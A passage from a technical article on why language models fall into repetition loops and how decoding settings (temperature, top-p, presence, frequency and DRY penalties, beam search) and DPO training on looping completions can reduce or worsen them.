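Temperature divides every difference between logits by $T$. At $T=1.5$, the gap of 2.89 shrinks to 1.93 and the odds fall to 6.9 to 1. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, so a higher temperature helps only because random draws pick the alternative more often.

How long sampling takes to leave a repetition loop depends on how probable the loop's tokens are. If each token of a 40-token loop has probability 0.999, the model completes another copy with probability $0.999^{40}$, or about 0.96. Sampling at temperature 1 then leaves the loop after about 25 copies, or 1,000 tokens, on average. If a single alternative has the remaining 0.001 probability at each step, the average falls to about 100 tokens at $T=1.5$ and rises to about 100,000 at $T=0.6$, which is more than most token limits allow.

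Most samplers also *truncate*: they discard unlikely tokens and rescale the rest. If $S$ is the set of tokens they keep, then

$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{w \in S} p(w)} \;\text{ for } v \in S, \qquad p'(v) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose cumulative probability reaches a threshold, and min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

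Truncation protects ordinary text from the thousands of poor tokens that each have a tiny probability, but in a loop it can also remove every token that would end the loop. In the 40-token loop, the looping token's probability alone exceeds a top-p threshold of 0.95, and min-p at 0.05 discards every token below about 5%, so either method leaves only the looping token. Sampling then gives the same result as greedy decoding, and a loop that would have lasted 25 copies without truncation runs to the token limit.

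The order of these steps also matters. According to Debian's *llama-server* manual page, llama.cpp, an engine for running models on one's own hardware, applies penalties first, then truncation, and temperature last by default. A higher temperature therefore cannot bring back a token that top-p has removed. Another engine, mistral.rs, applies temperature first and penalties last, according to its page *Sampling parameters*. In that order, a penalty has no effect once truncation has left only the looping token.

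Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, measured how common sampling settings affect repetition in two small models. They counted how often a new token continued a sequence of at least four tokens that was already in the context. This happened for 10.6% of tokens with plain sampling at temperature 1, and for 13.6% with a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.9.

According to Duan and colleagues, low temperatures suit precise reasoning but cause loops, while high temperatures often make the reasoning less accurate.

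### Penalties on single tokens

The simplest penalties subtract something from the logit of every token that has already appeared. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the two additive ones in a single formula:

$$z'_v = z_v - \alpha \cdot \text{count}(v) - \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}[v \text{ has appeared}]$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, $\alpha$ is the *frequency penalty*, subtracted for every appearance of the token, and $\beta$ is the *presence penalty*, subtracted only for the first.

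A presence penalty of 1.2 divides the odds in the example by $e^{1.2}$, or 3.3, which leaves them at 5.4 to 1, so greedy decoding still loops. vLLM, a widely used serving engine, accepts presence penalties up to 2, and Google Cloud's *content generation parameters* gives a maximum just below 2. Even a penalty of 2 leaves odds of 2.4 to 1, so neither allows a value high enough to change the greedy choice. A presence penalty can help at the start of a loop, when the looping token is less dominant, or when combined with random sampling.

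A frequency penalty of 0.3 adds up to 2.7 after nine appearances of a token and 3.0 after ten, so the model switches to another token only after the tenth. If the token occurs once in each copy of the repeated text, the reader has seen ten copies by then. Repetition also makes the looping token more probable, so in practice the switch usually comes later.

More seriously, a frequency penalty can cause loops in long reasoning, because it also grows for tokens that every text needs. After a hundred commas, a penalty of 0.3 has lowered the comma's logit by 30. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) ran the reasoning model QwQ-32B with this penalty and greedy decoding. On one AIME problem, the model repeated a token until the penalty became too large, then switched to another and repeated that. Across the frequency penalties and temperatures they tried, up to 87% of the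 model's AIME answers degenerated.

The older *repetition penalty* is multiplicative:

$$z'_v = \begin{cases} z_v/\theta & \text{if } v \text{ has appeared and } z_v > 0 \\ z_v \cdot \theta & \text{if } v \text{ has appeared and } z_v < 0 \end{cases}$$

The factor $\theta$ is typically between 1.1 and 1.3. Its effect depends on the size of the logits, although the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. If the looping token has a logit of 20 and the alternative has 17.11, the odds are 18 to 1 in favor of the looping token. With $\theta = 1.2$, the looping token's logit drops to 16.67, below the alternative, and greedy decoding leaves the loop. If the logits are 5 and 2.11, the odds are the same, but the looping token's logit drops only to 4.17 and the loop continues. A penalty that suits one model may therefore have no effect on another, or far too strong an effect.

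The repetition penalty is also the same whether a token is appearing for the second time or the two-hundredth. Ginart and colleagues found that even the penalty's best setting left loops in up to about 4% of answers at low temperature. At 1.5, the strongest setting they tried, up to 87% of QwQ-32B's answers to a set of graduate-level science questions degenerated.

Inference engines differ in which tokens their penalties count. In vLLM, the repetition penalty includes the prompt, while the presence and frequency penalties cover only the generated text. If a chat template ends each turn with the EOS token, a prompt with earlier turns already contains EOS. The repetition penalty then makes EOS less likely relative to tokens that haven't appeared, and the answer may run on. In llama.cpp, all three penalties consider only the last 64 tokens by default. When the model repeats a 200-token paragraph,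 the previous copy of the next token lies outside that window, so the penalties often miss it.

### When every plausible token has already appeared

A presence penalty helps in the example because the alternative token has not appeared yet. If both tokens have appeared, both logits drop by 1.2 and the odds stay at 18 to 1. The same is true of the repetition penalty, except for small changes that depend on the size of the logits.

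In a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens, nearly every word that fits has already appeared, so a presence penalty mainly favours words that don't fit. If the unused tokens have a combined probability of 0.1% at each step, a penalty of 1.5 raises that to about 0.45%, and plain sampling produces four or five stray tokens per thousand instead of one. The model card of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, suggests a presence penalty between 0 and 2 against endless repetition, but warns that higher values may occasionally cause language mixing and slightly worse performance (revision *Correct model card*). Stray tokens are a likely reason for this warning.

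### Penalties on repeated sequences

Because a loop repeats a sequence, a more precise remedy is *n-gram blocking*, which forbids any sequence of $n$ tokens from occurring twice. At each step, the program takes the last $n-1$ tokens, finds every earlier place where they occurred, and sets the logit of the token that followed to minus infinity. With $n=4$, this stops a loop before it completes a second copy of any four-token sequence, but it also prevents the model from correctly spelling a four-token name or variable more than once.

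*DRY*, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", lowers the logit gradually instead. For each candidate token $v$, the program finds the longest sequence at the end of the text that also occurs earlier and was followed there by $v$. If its length $n$ is at least $L$, then

$$z'_v = z_v - \lambda\,\beta^{\,n-L}$$

Weidmann and colleagues, one of whom invented the method, used $\lambda = 0.8$, $\beta = 1.75$ and $L = 2$. The penalty is 0.8 for a match of two tokens, 2.45 for four and 4.29 for five, so greedy decoding leaves the example loop at the fifth matching token. The penalty reaches 23 at eight tokens, enough to overcome the log-odds of 18 in the tightest loops that Chen and Wang measured.

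DRY exempts some tokens, called *sequence breakers*, which by default are the newline, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. A match cannot extend across them, which protects lists and speaker labels. On tables and dialogues from Qwen2.5-7B, DRY penalised tokens that the format required in 1.2% of steps with breakers, compared with 28.4% without. However, breakers can cause DRY to miss a loop made of very short lines, because a match never reaches two tokens if only one token sits between newlines. DRY can also miss loops in JSON with short keys and values, where colons and quotation marks keep interrupting the match.

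The Lempel-Ziv penalty of Ginart and colleagues is based on file compression, which stores repeated text as a short reference to an earlier copy. The program calculates how many bits a compressor would need for each candidate token and adds 0.15 times that number to the token's logit. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number is 17 for a token absent from the last 512 and between −1 and 0 for one that continues a repeated sequence. The difference is at most 18 bits, which adds 2.7 to the logit, slightly less than the 2.89 in the example. Yet Ginart and colleagues found practically no loops in QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, even with greedy decoding, and benchmark scores held up. The penalty probably works because it acts on the first repeats, before the loop becomes that strong.

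| Remedy in the example | Odds of continuing the loop | Does greedy decoding leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 to 1 | No |
| Temperature 1.5 | 6.9 to 1 | No |
| Presence penalty 1.2 | 5.4 to 1 | No |
| Presence penalty 2.0 | 2.4 to 1 | No |
| Frequency penalty 0.3, after 5 appearances | 4.0 to 1 | No |
| Frequency penalty 0.3, after 10 appearances | 0.9 to 1 | Yes |
| Lempel-Ziv penalty, largest possible gap | 1.2 to 1 | No |
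| DRY, four matching tokens | 1.6 to 1 | No |
| DRY, five matching tokens | 0.25 to 1 | Yes |
| 4-gram blocking, three matching tokens | 0 | Yes |

### What the penalties cost

Code, tables and JSON must repeat tokens, and penalties can make those tokens lose to wrong ones. If a program needs the variable `count` again, the model might give it probability 0.70 and the unused name `total` 0.25. A presence penalty of 1.5 divides the odds in favor of `count` by 4.5, so greedy decoding writes `total` instead. A frequency penalty grows with each appearance and can eventually override even a nearly certain token. If a JSON key has probability 0.9999 and a single wrong token has the remaining 0.0001, a penalty of 0.3 makes the wrong token more likely after 31 appearances, so a list of 50 records would break at the 32nd.

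Weidmann and colleagues measured such drawbacks on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using a version with compressed weights for the repetition test. MT-Bench grades conversation out of 10, MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school arithmetic.

| Setting | Tokens continuing a repeat of four or more | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.8% | 8.95 | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| Repetition penalty | 6.5% | 8.61 | 76.8% | 88.4% |
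| N-gram blocking | 3.5% | 8.12 | 71.4% | 81.2% |
| DRY | 4.2% | 8.97 | 79.1% | 92.0% |

N-gram blocking reduces repetition the most but lowers arithmetic scores by 11 points, since solutions have to restate quantities. DRY reduces repetition almost as much without measurably lowering scores. In a blind comparison of outputs from Qwen2.5-7B, crowdworkers preferred DRY's formatting in 64% of cases and that of a repetition penalty of 1.15 in 8%. Some noted that the repetition penalty broke bulleted lists or got speakers' names wrong.

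The repetition figures are less informative than they look because they measure the same event that DRY penalises and count necessary repeats along with loops. The main tests also stopped at 256 tokens, too early to show whether DRY prevents a reasoning model from looping for 30,000 tokens. The capability scores are more useful to a developer because they give a good reason to try DRY before a repetition penalty.

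DRY and the Lempel-Ziv penalty slow generation so little that speed hardly matters in this choice. DRY added 0.4% to the time per token with 4,000 tokens of context and 2.6% with 128,000. The Lempel-Ziv penalty lowered throughput by 0.55% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.03% on a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Beam search and contrastive search

*Beam search* compares longer stretches of text. It keeps $B$ partial answers, extends each with every possible next token, and keeps the $B$ results with the highest total log-probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests keeping 4 to 8 partial answers and recommends the method mainly for translation and summarisation.

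On its own, beam search tends to favour loops. Twenty looping tokens with probability 0.99 each have a joint probability of 0.82, while twenty tokens of new text at 0.5 each have a joint probability of about one in a million. Programs often divide the total log-probability by length so that short answers don't win automatically, but this makes looping worse because every extra copy of a tight loop improves the average. Without the division, each extra token lowers the score, so an answer that has already ended can beat one that keeps looping. Whether beam search helps or harms depends on how it scores finished answers. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* tested it on real failures alongside a presence penalty and DPO.

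*Contrastive search*, which Su and colleagues introduced in 2022, penalises a token if the network represents it in nearly the same way as an earlier one. Among the $k$ most probable tokens, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\,p(v) \;-\; \alpha \max_{j<t} \cos(h_v, h_j)$$

The vector $h_v$ is the network's internal representation of the candidate, $h_j$ is that of an earlier token, and their cosine is near 1 when they point the same way. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the looping token's higher probability in the example gives it a lead of $0.4 \times 0.85 = 0.34$ over the alternative. To be chosen, the alternative must have a similarity at least 0.57 lower. Duan and colleagues found that in deep loops, successive copies of a repeated token have almost identical representations, with a cosine close to 1. The looping token therefore gets nearly the full penalty, but the method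 still needs an alternative whose representation is very different from those of all earlier tokens. The method also has to run the network on each of the $k$ candidates to get their representations.

*Contrastive decoding* has a similar name but works differently, penalising tokens that a smaller model also favours. Weidmann and colleagues found that it increased repetition from 12.4% to 14.5% of tokens across three models.

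### Stopping and trying again

Ordinary decoding picks one token at a time and, as the machine-learning author Raschka points out, never checks whether a paragraph is repeating. vLLM now has an optional check for this. The developer sets the shortest and longest pattern to look for and the number of repeats allowed, and the engine stops the output when a pattern reaches that number. With a limit of four repeats, a 40-token loop ends after about 160 tokens instead of continuing to the token limit. A separate setting caps the number of reasoning tokens, which can also stop a model that keeps repeating the same reasoning in different words.

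Stopping a looping response saves time but doesn't produce an answer, so the program has to try again. If each attempt loops with probability 0.1, independently of the others, three attempts all loop in only one request in a thousand. But if one prompt in ten always loops and the others never do, the loop rate is also 10%, and retrying achieves nothing. Real models fall in between, since loops are more common on hard problems. Under greedy decoding, a retry is pointless unless the program changes something, such as the temperature. A program can also go back to just before the loop and forbid the token that started it. This keeps the good part of the answer, though the model may soon return to the same loop.

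### Current settings

The engines' own defaults provide little protection. They apply when neither the user nor a settings file supplied with the model specifies otherwise. In this table, the figures for vLLM come from its documentation and those for llama.cpp from Debian.

| Default | vLLM | llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Top-k | Off | 40 |
| Top-p | Off | 0.95 |
| Min-p | Off | 0.05 |
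| Repetition, presence and frequency penalties | Off | Off |
| DRY | No setting for it | Available, off; looks back 64 tokens |
| Output limit | 16 tokens in the Python interface | None |

With its default settings, llama.cpp would therefore never leave the 40-token loop described above, and it sets no output limit that would end the loop. Turning on DRY isn't enough for long loops either, because its default window is also 64 tokens. Weidmann and colleagues used a window of 1,024 tokens.

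N-gram blocking in vLLM requires custom code, according to a forum answer titled *Speeding up vllm inference for Qwen2.5-VL*. Ollama, a program for running models locally, applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default in 2025, according to a blog's *llm sampling parameters guide* (2025), while llama.cpp applied none. The same model, with the same weights, could therefore loop in one program but not in the other.

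Model makers usually recommend a fairly high temperature. Ginart and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ generally need at least 0.5 to 0.7 to avoid loops. For Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, the model card, as copied in AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.5 9B*, recommends a temperature of 1.0, top-p of 0.95, top-k of 20 and a presence penalty of 1.5. The Qwen3.6-27B card, reproduced in FriendliAI's *Qwen3.6 Highlights*, recommends the same temperature, top-p and top-k for general reasoning tasks but a presence penalty of 0. The newer model may need the penalty less, but it is also three times as large, so the cards alone are not enough to tell whether better training is the reason.

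Even a model developer's recommended settings can be uncertain. On Qwen's page for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a user reported that the model card recommended a presence penalty of 1.5 in one section and 2.0 in another, both for non-reasoning mode. The user later found that the two sections agreed.

### How far decoding remedies go

These remedies are well worth trying before training because they need no training pairs or training run, work immediately, and can be undone just as fast. They can also vary from one request to the next. The same model can write stories with DRY and produce JSON without it, whereas a change to the weights affects both. Customers who can use a model only through an online service often have no other option. For verbatim loops, DRY and the Lempel-Ziv penalty also appear to cause almost no loss of accuracy or speed. Anyone who claims that DPO is worth the added work should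 therefore compare it with both the untreated model and the same model under well-chosen decoding settings.

Under a decoding-time penalty, the model still gives the wrong tokens too much probability. If the penalty blocks one sentence, the model can make the same point in different words, and Weidmann and colleagues acknowledge that DRY doesn't address repetition of meaning. If the model hasn't learned the next step of a proof, forbidding an easier step won't supply it. Pipis and colleagues describe how OpenThinker-3 1.5B made the same mistake in a divisibility problem, reached the same contradiction and started again several times. Each round made progress, so the fault was a mathematical error that no penalty on repeated tokens could correct.

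One user in the NVIDIA forum thread *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed* tried many combinations of settings, starting with the recommended settings. The model kept revising finished files and repeating tool calls, and even the most stable combination failed at around 30,000 tokens of context. This is a single report and the cause may have been a software fault, but token penalties often miss this kind of behaviour.

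Decoding settings are also easily lost when someone else runs the model. The publisher of an open model can put recommended settings in `generation_config.json`, which some programs, such as vLLM's server, load by default. But other programs may ignore the file, any user can override it, and it cannot add a remedy that the engine lacks. To make the model itself less likely to loop, the publisher has to change its weights.

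## How the DPO loss acts on a looping completion

Training moves a model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The *gradient* of the loss gives that direction. For one DPO pair it is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\bigl[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr]$$

where the *margin* $m = \beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)$ measures how far training has already separated the two completions. Inside the brackets, the first term pushes the probability of the chosen completion up and the second pushes that of the rejected one down, though their combined effect can still lower both. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the same for every token in the pair. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, so a pair that the model already separates well has little further effect.

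### From the pair to single tokens

The log-probability of a completion is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the bracket splits into one term per token. If the chosen and rejected completions begin with the same tokens, each of those tokens has the same context and probability in both. Its two terms therefore cancel, and only the tokens from the first difference onward affect the loss.

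From there on, the effect of a token depends on its probability. If $u_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $p_v$ its probability, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p_v}{\partial u_v} = 1 - p_v, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_v}{\partial u_k} = -p_k \;\text{ for any other token } k$$

A rejected token with probability $p$ therefore gets a downward push of $1-p$ on its logit. Suppose the token that starts a loop has probability 0.4 and a token deep inside the loop has probability 0.99. The pushes are 0.6 and 0.01, so the loss acts sixty times as strongly on the first token as on any one token deep inside the loop.

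The downward push on the looping token's logit at the start of the loop is even stronger if the chosen and rejected completions first diverge at that token. Raising the chosen token then lowers the looping token's logit by a further 0.4, for a total push of 1. The chosen token's logit rises by 1, and the terms for all other tokens cancel.

In most pairs, however, the two answers are sampled separately and usually diverge within a few words, so the rejected one may contain 200 tokens of sensible text before it loops. If those tokens have an average probability of 0.6, their pushes add up to 80, far more than a loop contributes. Over many pairs these pushes should largely cancel, because similar wording also appears in chosen completions, while loops appear only in rejected ones. With few pairs, much of the training lowers the probability of good text.

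### How many copies a rejected example needs

Take a 40-token sentence that the rejected completion contains 16 times. The chosen completion includes the sentence once and then moves on, so the first copy cancels. That leaves 600 tokens, made up of the entry token and 599 tokens at 0.99. The same calculation for shorter loops gives:

| Copies in the rejected text | Push on the entry token | Total push on the rest of the loop | Entry token's share |
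|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.19 | 34% |
| 8 | 0.6 | 2.79 | 18% |
| 16 | 0.6 | 5.99 | 9% |

In a real loop, token probabilities rise with each copy. If the tokens after the entry have probability 0.9 in the second copy, 0.99 in the third and 0.999 in every later copy, the second copy provides 83% of the total push and the last thirteen copies together provide less than 10%. By this measure, two or three copies are enough to provide most of the push.

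When a loop is long, the loss can also fall a lot without the loop breaking, because the margin sums the small changes at all positions. If the log-probability of each of 600 tokens falls by 0.05, the log-probability of the rejected completion falls by 30. With $\beta = 0.1$ this gives a margin of 3, and $\sigma(-m)$ drops from 0.5 to 0.05. But a token that started with probability 0.99 still has probability 0.94, so greedy decoding keeps looping. With two copies, the same margin requires an average log-probability drop of 0.75 per token, which lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.47.

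However, *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, the one direct test of copy numbers, compared rejected examples with 2, 4, 8 and 16 copies and found that 8, 16 or a mixture worked best. The calculation probably disagrees with this result because it treats each position separately, although all positions share one set of weights. The contexts deep inside a loop are nearly identical, so their small pushes probably change the weights in the same direction and add up to more than the push at the entrance. Long examples also train the model on contexts that already contain many repeats, which matters if it enters loops in ways that the training pairs don't include. A mixture of short and long loops is the sensible choice because the short ones teach the model not to enter a loop and the long ones teach it how to get out.

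### The end-of-sequence token

A looping completion cut off at the token limit contains no EOS. If the training software adds one anyway, the rejected example ends with an EOS in the middle of a loop, and DPO lowers the probability of EOS there.

This mistake does more harm than one would expect from a single token. Deep in a loop, EOS might have a probability of one in a million, so the downward push on it is almost exactly 1, a hundred times the push on a looping token. By the second formula above, the same step raises the logit of the token that continues the loop by 0.99. One added EOS therefore cancels about a sixth of the total push against the 16-copy loop. The real EOS at the end of the chosen completion does little to offset this. If the model already gives that EOS a probability of 0.9, the upward push on it is only 0.1, and the pair as a whole pushes against stopping.

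For a model that doesn't stop after a complete answer, the best pair has the same answer in both completions, followed by EOS in the chosen one and by more text in the rejected one. The completions first differ where the model should stop, so EOS gets an upward push of 1 and the first superfluous token gets a downward push of 1.

Training libraries differ in how they end completions. According to its source code, EasyDeL adds an EOS "in any case". Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation doesn't specify whether TRL, a widely used library, adds one to plain text. For conversational data, TRL applies the model's chat template, and most templates close every assistant turn with an end marker, whether or not the model produced it. LLaMA-Factory, which *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* used, also formats conversations with a template. The developer should print the last few token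 IDs of some rejected examples just before they enter the loss. If a loop ends in EOS or an end-of-turn marker, the fix is to remove that token or exclude it from the loss, while keeping the one in the chosen completion.

### How truncation hides the loop

Libraries also truncate long examples. By default, TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of the prompt and completion combined. If the prompt has 200 tokens and the loop begins after 900 tokens of the answer, truncation removes the entire loop. The rejected completion is then 824 tokens of normal text, and DPO makes that text less probable. If the chosen completion starts with the same 824 tokens, the two examples become identical, so the gradient is zero and the loss stays at 0.69.

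TRL used to offer the opposite setting, keeping the end. This preserves the later part of a long loop but may remove both the prompt and the entry token. In *Remove truncation_mode from DPO*, albertvillanova (2026) proposed dropping the choice, and another TRL maintainer, qgallouedec, then compared other libraries. LLaMA-Factory mostly keeps the start. Axolotl drops pairs that are too long, which could delete most of a dataset of loops. OpenRLHF shortens the text and then forces the last token to be EOS, which gives a truncated loop the false ending described above. The maintainers kept the setting because they wanted to add an option to drop long pairs, but TRL now supports only keeping the start and will remove the other mode in version 2.0.

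Truncation can remove the EOS token even when a library adds it first. In Hugging Face's *test dpo trainer*, a test file for an older TRL version, completions cut to their maximum length have no EOS. Omitting the EOS is right for a looping completion but wrong for a chosen answer, because the answer then gives the model no example of stopping.

The safest approach is to shorten loops before training. A developer can cut the rejected text after the desired number of copies, set the length limit above the longest remaining pair, and count how many examples the library still truncates. Reasoning models may begin looping after thousands of tokens, so they need a limit far above 1,024, which takes more memory.

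### When the chosen completion loses probability too

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both completions become less probable. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen completion drops by 10 and that of the rejected one by 50. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 4 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02, although the chosen completion is 22,000 times less probable than before.

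Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement* and show that it can happen even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, while the probability of "Yes" rose. "No" and "Never" have similar representations in the network. The part they share cancels in the update, and the remainder can raise the probability of a token with the opposite meaning. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over other responses, and its refusal rate fell from 74% to 33%.

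Displacement can also be harmless, as when probability moves from "Yes" to "yes". In a loop, probability might move to the same sentence with a different first word, which would start a new loop. A developer should therefore read some outputs after training, even if the detector finds fewer exact repeats.

To predict which pairs cause displacement, Razin and colleagues add up the network's internal representations over each completion, giving vectors $H_w$ and $H_l$, and compute the *CHES score*:

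$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

The higher the score, the more probability the chosen completion tends to lose. Each copy in a loop adds to $H_l$, so a longer loop raises the score if the two completions have generally similar representations. This is another reason for caution with many copies, though it is an inference from the formula, not a result measured on loops.

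Some loss of probability is unavoidable when the chosen completions come from the model itself. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier proof that the average log-ratio over fresh samples from the reference model can never be positive. Probabilities add up to 1, so if a model makes some of its typical outputs more probable, others must become less so. The chosen completions in loop pairs are only those that don't loop, so their average log-ratio can be slightly positive. If 10% of outputs loop, the total probability of the other 90% can grow by at most a factor of $1/0.9$, so their average log-ratio cannot exceed 0.11. A slightly negative average for the chosen completions is therefore no cause for alarm.

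### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain where the probability taken from a rejected token goes. The update that lowers the rejected token's logit raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's probability, so the most probable token gains most. If the rejected token was already improbable, nearly all the other tokens can lose probability while the top token gains it. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*.

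A small example shows how strongly it depends on the rejected token. Four tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005, and each row applies the same step against one of them:

| Rejected token | Top token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| The fourth | 0.980 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| The top token | 0.866 | 0.110 | 0.018 | 0.006 |

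Pushing down the improbable token frees only 0.005 of probability, but the second token loses 0.063 because the top token gains so much. Pushing down the top token instead raises the probability of all the others.

Ren and Sutherland measured the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 ordinary preference pairs. Every kind of response they tracked, including the chosen ones, became less probable during DPO. They also summed the log-probabilities of the model's top token at each position of the chosen text. This sum rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data), faster than supervised fine-tuning raised the probability of the chosen text itself.

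They suggest that this may cause repetition, because text with repeated phrases is easier to sample as a model becomes more confident in its top choices. DPO on unsuitable pairs could therefore produce the loops that a developer wants to remove. Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), makes the same connection and adds that squeezing moves probability towards frequent tokens. Neither work reports a loop rate, so the link is still a plausible hypothesis.

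Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, report that their DPO models sometimes began to generate repeated tokens or unwanted symbols at learning rates of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$. They attribute this to an overly strong penalty on rejected text and expect that even a lower rate could ruin the model after enough steps.

The effect on loops depends largely on whether the model or a developer wrote the rejected text. When the model generated the loop, the looping tokens are its own top choices, and lowering their probability spreads it to alternatives, as in the last row of the table. The thesis gives the same explanation for why training on a model's own outputs reduces squeezing. A loop written by a developer is riskier where the repetition starts, because the model may have given repeating the sentence very little probability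 there.

### Drift towards longer answers

DPO can also make answers longer. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model in three rounds. In the second and third rounds, the latest version of the model wrote new answers and a reward model chose the better one of each pair. By the third round, the chat model's answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's and contained what they call "meaningless repetition" and needlessly complex reasoning.

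Their repair adds a length term to the margin:

$$m' = m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha = 0.02$. When the chosen answer is longer, the length term already supplies part of the margin, so the gradient is smaller. Answers stayed close to GPT-4's length, and the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 50.5% instead of 45.5%. But its score on school arithmetic fell from 72% before training to 66% after the third round.

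Loop pairs have the opposite bias, because the rejected completion is nearly always longer. With a chosen answer of 200 tokens and a loop of 800, the length term is −12. At $\beta = 0.1$, the pair then pushes at almost full strength until the difference between the log-ratios approaches 120, and by then the model may have drifted far from the reference. This length term therefore suits general preference data but not loop pairs. The more likely danger with loop pairs is that the model learns to give short answers to questions that need long ones. *Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, 2025) reports a similar problem, where a length-regularised form of DPO shortened responses but did worse than plain DPO on mathematics and code.

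### Repairs to the loss

The most common repair for displacement is a likelihood term on the chosen text, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which keeps raising its probability after the DPO factor has faded. The Ling Team used a weight of 0.05. Weights are hard to compare between libraries because their effect depends on whether the term is summed or averaged over tokens. A weight of 0.05 equals DPO's own initial factor at $\beta = 0.1$ if the term is summed, but the term is 200 times weaker if it is averaged over a 200-token answer. In TRL, a developer adds this term by combining the `sigmoid` and `sft` losses with chosen weights. Swift, another training toolkit, has the `rpo_alpha` setting for it.

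DPOP, a variant by Pal and colleagues, adds a likelihood term only when the chosen completion has become less probable than it is under the reference model. With the weight of 50 that Xie and colleagues used in their comparison, the term makes the push on the chosen text 51 times as strong. However, in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, removing pairs with high CHES scores worked better than adding a likelihood term, so it is worth improving the pairs before changing the loss.

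Other fixes weaken the downward push on the rejected completion. Xie and colleagues replace the rejected log-ratio with $\max(0, \log \rho(y_l))$, which removes the penalty whenever the rejected completion is no more probable than under the reference model. This made training more stable at high learning rates, but it would not make loops less likely. At the start of training, a loop has exactly its reference probability, so the modified loss would only stop it from becoming more probable, and a token with probability 0.99 would stay at 0.99.

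More recent work aims at the squeezing effect directly:

- *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing in models that handle images and text to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already considers unlikely but that still produce a large gradient.
- *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. Its repair computes each gradient at a slightly worse nearby point, which counteracts that growth.
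- *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* uses prior knowledge about the answers to soften the push on the rejected one.

None of the three targets loops, and a model's own loops are the opposite of easy negatives.

Ren and Sutherland propose supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected completions before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model beat the ordinary one in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3. If the rejected completions were loops, this method would first train the model to loop. Pipis and colleagues found that even one looping example in a thousand produced self-reinforcement in a small network. Fine-tuning on the chosen completions alone, which Swift recommends, is safer. It should be brief, because Ren and Sutherland found that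 longer fine-tuning made the later drop in probability worse.

*Length normalisation* divides each completion's log-ratio by its number of tokens, so a long loop cannot build up a margin through length alone. TRL offers it as `sigmoid_norm`. In loop pairs, it also shrinks the push on the entry token with every added copy and stops shared openings from cancelling. If the chosen completion has 200 tokens and the rejected one 640, each shared token is weighted $1/200$ in the first and $1/640$ in the second, which leaves a small upward push on the common text.

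TRL's `ld_alpha` setting reduces the weight of tokens beyond the length of the shorter completion, and at zero it ignores them. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the loop begins at token 300, a value of zero removes the entire loop from training. Swift's documentation describes the same setting as applying beyond the shared prefix, which would be a different rule, so developers should check the code before using it.

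*Masking* fits loops better. The Ling Team had pairs with identical reasoning but different formatting, and computed the loss only on the formatting tokens so that DPO didn't penalise valid reasoning. Scores rose on all seven benchmarks they report, in one case from 57% to 64%. A developer can likewise exclude everything before the loop from the rejected side, so the 200 ordinary tokens in the earlier example no longer get a push of 80. The chosen completion should continue from the same opening to keep the two sides balanced. Masking everything except the token at which the loop begins is the idea behind FTPO.

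### Unlikelihood and the Cringe loss

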